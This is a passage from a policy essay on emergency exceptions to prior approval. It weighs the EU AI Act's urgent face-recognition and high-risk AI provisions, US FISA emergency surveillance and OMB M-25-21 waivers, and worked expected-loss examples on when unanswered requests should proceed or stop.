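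The exception has limits beyond the 24-hour deadline. According to *Recital 35*, on the European Commission's website, it applies only when getting authorisation first is "effectively and objectively impossible". Police must keep the use to a minimum and explain why they did not ask earlier. Recitals help judges interpret a law but are not binding on their own. Under Article 5, judges may also authorise a system only if police have assessed its effects on fundamental rights. In urgent cases, police may register the system in an EU database late, but they still need the assessment.

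Police must request authorisation within 24 hours, but Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's decision and leaves the detailed procedure to national law. If police ask after a day and the judge takes three more, the cameras could run for four days without authorisation. A national legislature could prevent this by requiring a decision within a day and making police stop if they have not received one by then.

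### What deletion cannot undo

Suppose the cameras scan 50,000 passengers and wrongly match one in 10,000 to the abductor, producing five false matches. If officers arrest one of these passengers on Saturday night and the judge refuses authorisation on Monday, deleting the match does not undo the night he spent in a cell. His employer may already have heard about the arrest.

The EU AI Act forbids any decision based solely on the software's output that has an adverse legal effect on a person. An officer should therefore check the passenger's identity before arresting him. This will prevent some wrongful arrests but not all, since an officer looking for a man who resembles the passenger may also mistake the passenger for him.

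Deletion could also make it harder for the passenger to complain. The police will usually have a record of the arrest, but the deleted match may have been the best evidence of how weak their case was.

American surveillance law is less strict about what happens after a refusal. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs secret surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists, the Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance and apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally may not use what it learned, but the Attorney General can make an exception for information that indicates a threat of death or serious injury. Officers who overhear where a kidnapper is holding someone could therefore be allowed to act on that information. But the exception also gives officers a reason to try surveillance that a court might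 not have approved.

### Recorded footage and unassessed systems

*Article 26*, also on the European Commission's website, requires police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face to request authorisation in advance, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the crime.

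Article 26 does not require an emergency. The harm from delay makes this hard to defend, because a recording will usually still exist tomorrow. Delay might matter if the suspect is about to attack someone else, but an exception limited to urgent searches would cover that case. As written, the rule reduces harmful delays in a few investigations but risks unjustified searches in many that could have waited.

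Article 46(2) of the same law covers urgent use of a high-risk AI system without the usual authorisation. Because the missing approval is for the whole system, one mistake can affect everyone it is used on. If rescuers use unassessed software to find survivors after an earthquake, a flaw could send every team to the wrong streets. But a full assessment might take months, and people trapped under rubble have only days.

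These provisions apply from different dates. The rule on urgent live identification has been in force since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the law in July, left that rule unchanged but postponed the 48-hour rule from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems already on the market by then, police may have until 2 August 2030. The amendment did not postpone the part of the law that contains Article 46, so that article has applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has little practical effect yet, because most of the requirements it relaxes do not apply until later.

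### The American waiver

American federal agencies can exempt an AI system from a safeguard instead of seeking approval after each use. The current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. They cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their likely effects, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer appeals.

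An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements for a particular system, but must first find in writing that compliance "would increase risks to safety or rights overall" or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The first ground closely matches the objection from delay. If an agency can show that human checks on emergency rent payments cause more harm through evictions than they prevent by stopping bad payments, it has a good case for a waiver. The second ground is more worrying, because a safeguard can impede an agency without harming the people it serves.

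The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision to more junior staff. She must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary with her reasons where the law allows, and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. But nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver, and a system that handles 50,000 files a month makes 600,000 decisions between certifications. Waiving human checks therefore reduces errors caused by delay, but relies on the remaining safeguards to prevent wrong actions.

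Many systems will not need a waiver to act without approval. M-25-21 requires human oversight suited to the use, but it does not require a person to approve every action. A footnote gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, so requiring approval would be impracticable. The agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

The waiver predates M-25-21. The law firm Hunton explains that M-25-21 essentially replaced a Biden administration memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The older memorandum had the same two grounds for a waiver in almost the same words, along with the ban on delegation, the annual certification, the 30-day report and the public summary.

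The 2024 memorandum exempted agencies that were only evaluating a product or testing it under controlled conditions. The more important change in M-25-21 is that it also exempts pilot programmes of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the usual safeguards where practicable and let people opt out where possible. This lets an agency learn sooner whether a system helps, but its mistakes may harm some claimants before the agency has fully tested it.

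The two memoranda also differ in how they treat the harm from not using AI. The 2024 version told agencies not to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks, and suggested shorter waiting times as one measure of benefit. M-25-21 asks agencies to assess the effects of "using or not using AI". That comparison is useful but does not fully address prior approval, because an agency can use software to find tenants at risk of eviction and still make every payment wait for an officer. The agency also needs to compare the effects of paying with and without the wait.

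### Making the wait safer or shorter

An agency can often reduce the harm from waiting without giving up prior approval. In the worked example of an approval rule, a holding measure that removed 80% of the danger would extend the acceptable wait from about 25 hours to about five days.

For a tenant who owes $1,200, the measure might be a $300 payment to persuade the landlord to postpone the eviction. If the officer later finds that the tenant did not qualify, the agency has lost at most $300. But the landlord may refuse, and the measure does not reduce the risk that the officer wrongly rejects the full payment.

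Holding measures can also do irreversible harm. A bank that freezes a customer's account while it investigates one suspicious transfer may cause her to miss a rent payment. Holding only the suspicious transfer would be safer. A holding measure should also end automatically unless somebody renews it, because a temporary freeze that nobody reviews can easily last for months.

Keeping a reviewer on call shortens the approval time itself. Suppose a separate desk handles only urgent requests, reviews take an hour on average, and the reviewer is busy 20% of the time. By the queueing formula used earlier, an answer takes about 75 minutes on average, compared with 20 hours at a desk that is busy 95% of the time. However, the reviewer must also be paid for idle time, so at $60 an hour each urgent review costs $300, compared with about $63 at the busy desk. That may be too much to spend on a disputed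 parking fine, but it is a small amount to spend on preventing an eviction.

Faster answers do not prevent wrongful refusals, and a night reviewer who knows less about the work than her daytime colleagues could wrongly refuse even more requests. The desk also needs a way to decide which requests are urgent, or applicants will learn to call everything an emergency.

### When nobody answers in time

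Even a good system will sometimes leave a request unanswered, so the rule should state what happens at the deadline. Otherwise, silence amounts to a refusal that nobody decided on.

The action threshold determines the choice between "proceed" and "stop". Suppose software makes two proposals, each with a 70% chance of being warranted, and no officer has answered either by the deadline. One would pay emergency rent to a tenant facing eviction, and the other would suspend the benefit of a woman with no savings. As before, *A* is the loss from acting wrongly and *W* is the loss from waiting wrongly. The losses might be as follows.

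| Proposal | *A* | *W* | Expected loss if it proceeds | Expected loss if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay emergency rent | 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Suspend a benefit | 8 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The rent should be paid and the benefit should continue, even though the software is equally likely to be right about both, because the threshold is 20% for the payment and about 89% for the suspension. An agency with a single default for all its software would make the wrong decision in one of the two cases.

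An agency should estimate the chance that a request is warranted from the requests still unanswered at the deadline, which may be weaker than the rest. Suppose 700 of 1,000 requests are warranted, and officers deal with the 800 clearest by the deadline, 620 of which are warranted. Of the 200 left, 80 are warranted, so the chance has fallen from 70% to 40%. The agency should still pay emergency rent, but if wrongly proceeding and wrongly stopping were equally bad, the right default would change from "proceed" to "stop".

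The deadline must also leave enough time to act. If the eviction is at ten on Wednesday and a payment takes two hours to arrive, the latest useful deadline is eight o'clock.

When the danger is spread evenly over time, no single moment stands out, and the best deadline depends on when an answer is likely. In the earlier worked example, waiting an hour loses 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007, and a reviewer's answer is worth 0.18 − 0.035, or 0.145. Another hour is therefore worth waiting only if the chance of an answer in that hour is above about 5%. If officers are at their desks until five on Friday, it may make sense to wait until then. But if the office then stays closed until nine on Monday, the wait would be another 64 hours, far longer than the roughly 25 that the review is worth, so the action should proceed at five on Friday if no answer has come.

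If unanswered requests default to "proceed", an overloaded office approves risky actions by neglecting them, and a fraudster can try to slip a false claim through by flooding the queue. If they default to "stop", an office that wants to save money can refuse people by not answering. Publishing how many requests reach the deadline unanswered would help expose both problems.

### When to allow action without approval

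Ghanem proposes rules for when security software may act without a person approving each action. If an action does little harm when wrong, is easy to undo and check, and is hard for an attacker to manipulate, the software may act regardless of how much time there is for review. The software may also act when a competent person could not review the action in time, provided the action is reversible or an independent check can verify it. For example, it may block a suspicious source of internet traffic if the block expires automatically and people later check a sample of its decisions. This reduces errors caused by waiting for a review that could not have finished in time.

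The proposal is less useful when the action is irreversible, no independent check exists and only minutes remain. In that case, Ghanem would not let the software act alone, which means accepting that waiting will sometimes be the wrong choice. That may be reasonable in most of computer security, because a company can often restore a damaged system from a backup. It would be a poor general rule for heart patients, and Ghanem accepts that physical systems need to be handled separately.

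Ghanem also compares the decision window with the review time alone, excluding time in the queue. If a review takes ten minutes but the file waits three days, a payment the tenant needs tomorrow would not qualify on grounds of time. The obvious remedy is to move her file to the front of the queue. Until the agency can do that, it should compare the window with the full approval time, because she will be evicted whether the delay comes from a difficult review or a shortage of staff.

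Acting before approval is justified only when the harm is imminent and approval would come too late to prevent it. Imminence works better as a test here than in OpenAI's threshold for telling the police, because here a danger that is not imminent still goes to a reviewer. Officials also should not be able to create the emergency by delaying their request. In Sarah Tenenbaum's case, the agency had several days to apply for a court order.

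The official should also take the least irreversible step that is enough to prevent the harm. If a night visit would keep a child safe until morning, the official does not need to remove her. But officials should not choose a step that won't prevent the harm just because it is easy to reverse.

When an official acts before getting approval, someone with the power to reverse whatever can still be reversed must promptly review the decision. The reviewer should judge it on what the official knew at the time, and the person affected should learn what happened. In *R. v. Tse* (2012), police had listened to a kidnapped man's calls to his family for about 24 hours before getting a judge's authorisation. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that police could do this to prevent serious and imminent harm. But it struck down the law that allowed it because police never had to tell the people whose calls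 they intercepted, which left those people little chance to complain.

These conditions set no minimum probability of harm. A false claim of imminent eviction can be as vivid as a true one, so the chance that the action is warranted must still be above the action threshold.

### Whether emergency exceptions become routine

The strongest worry about acting first is that officials will come to treat every case as an emergency and that reviewers will approve whatever has already happened. The New York child welfare agency that removed Sarah Tenenbaum, for example, treated emergency removal as its standard procedure.

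Emergency surveillance in the United States grew quickly. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate in 2003 that he had authorised more than 170 emergency FISA operations in the previous year, over three times the total for the preceding 23 years. Congress has also extended the deadline for seeking court approval afterwards, from 24 hours in the original 1978 law to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

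The attacks of September 2001 caused some of this growth by leading to many more urgent investigations, and the figures are not evidence that Ashcroft used the power without good reason. Still, they show how quickly a rare exception can become common. The longer time limits also suggest that legislators may respond to heavy use by relaxing the rule.

Refusals in these systems are rare. From 1979 to 2012, the FISA court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, according to the government's annual reports. Later figures, which the federal courts' administrative office compiles differently, show a higher refusal rate. In 2017 the court refused 26 of 1,614 applications completely and 50 in part, and modified another 391, so it changed or refused about 29% of them. These totals combine emergency and ordinary applications, so they do not show how often the court refuses once surveillance has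 begun. Sweden offers a closer comparison. Judges there ended emergency care early in only 0.6% of the child protection cases that Helénsdotter studied.

A low refusal rate does not show how many mistakes reviewers miss. If they refuse to approve 10 of 1,000 emergency actions, they may have caught all 10 unjustified ones, or only 10 of 200. The prospect of review may also deter officials from acting on weak evidence, even if reviewers never refuse approval.

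One experiment suggests that judges can review a past decision fairly. For *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich gave more than 900 American judges hypothetical cases. Some decided whether police had enough evidence for a proposed search, while others decided the same question after the search had found something incriminating. The two groups ruled similarly. However, the judges were reading about strangers, and an official who reviews her own colleagues' emergency decisions every week may find it harder to tell them they were wrong.

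As with OpenAI's decisions about telling the police, an independent panel could reassess a sample of old emergency files without knowing how each case ended. If the panel would have refused 15% and the agency's reviewers refused 1%, the reviewers are probably approving too many.

The EU AI Act requires national authorities to report each year how many decisions judges made on requests to authorise live face recognition, and with what results. These reports will provide some evidence, but they would be more useful if they separated requests made before police started using the system from those made after. If police in one city acted first in 40 of 50 cases, the city would probably need a judge on call at night, and few of those cases would then still qualify for the exception for urgent cases.
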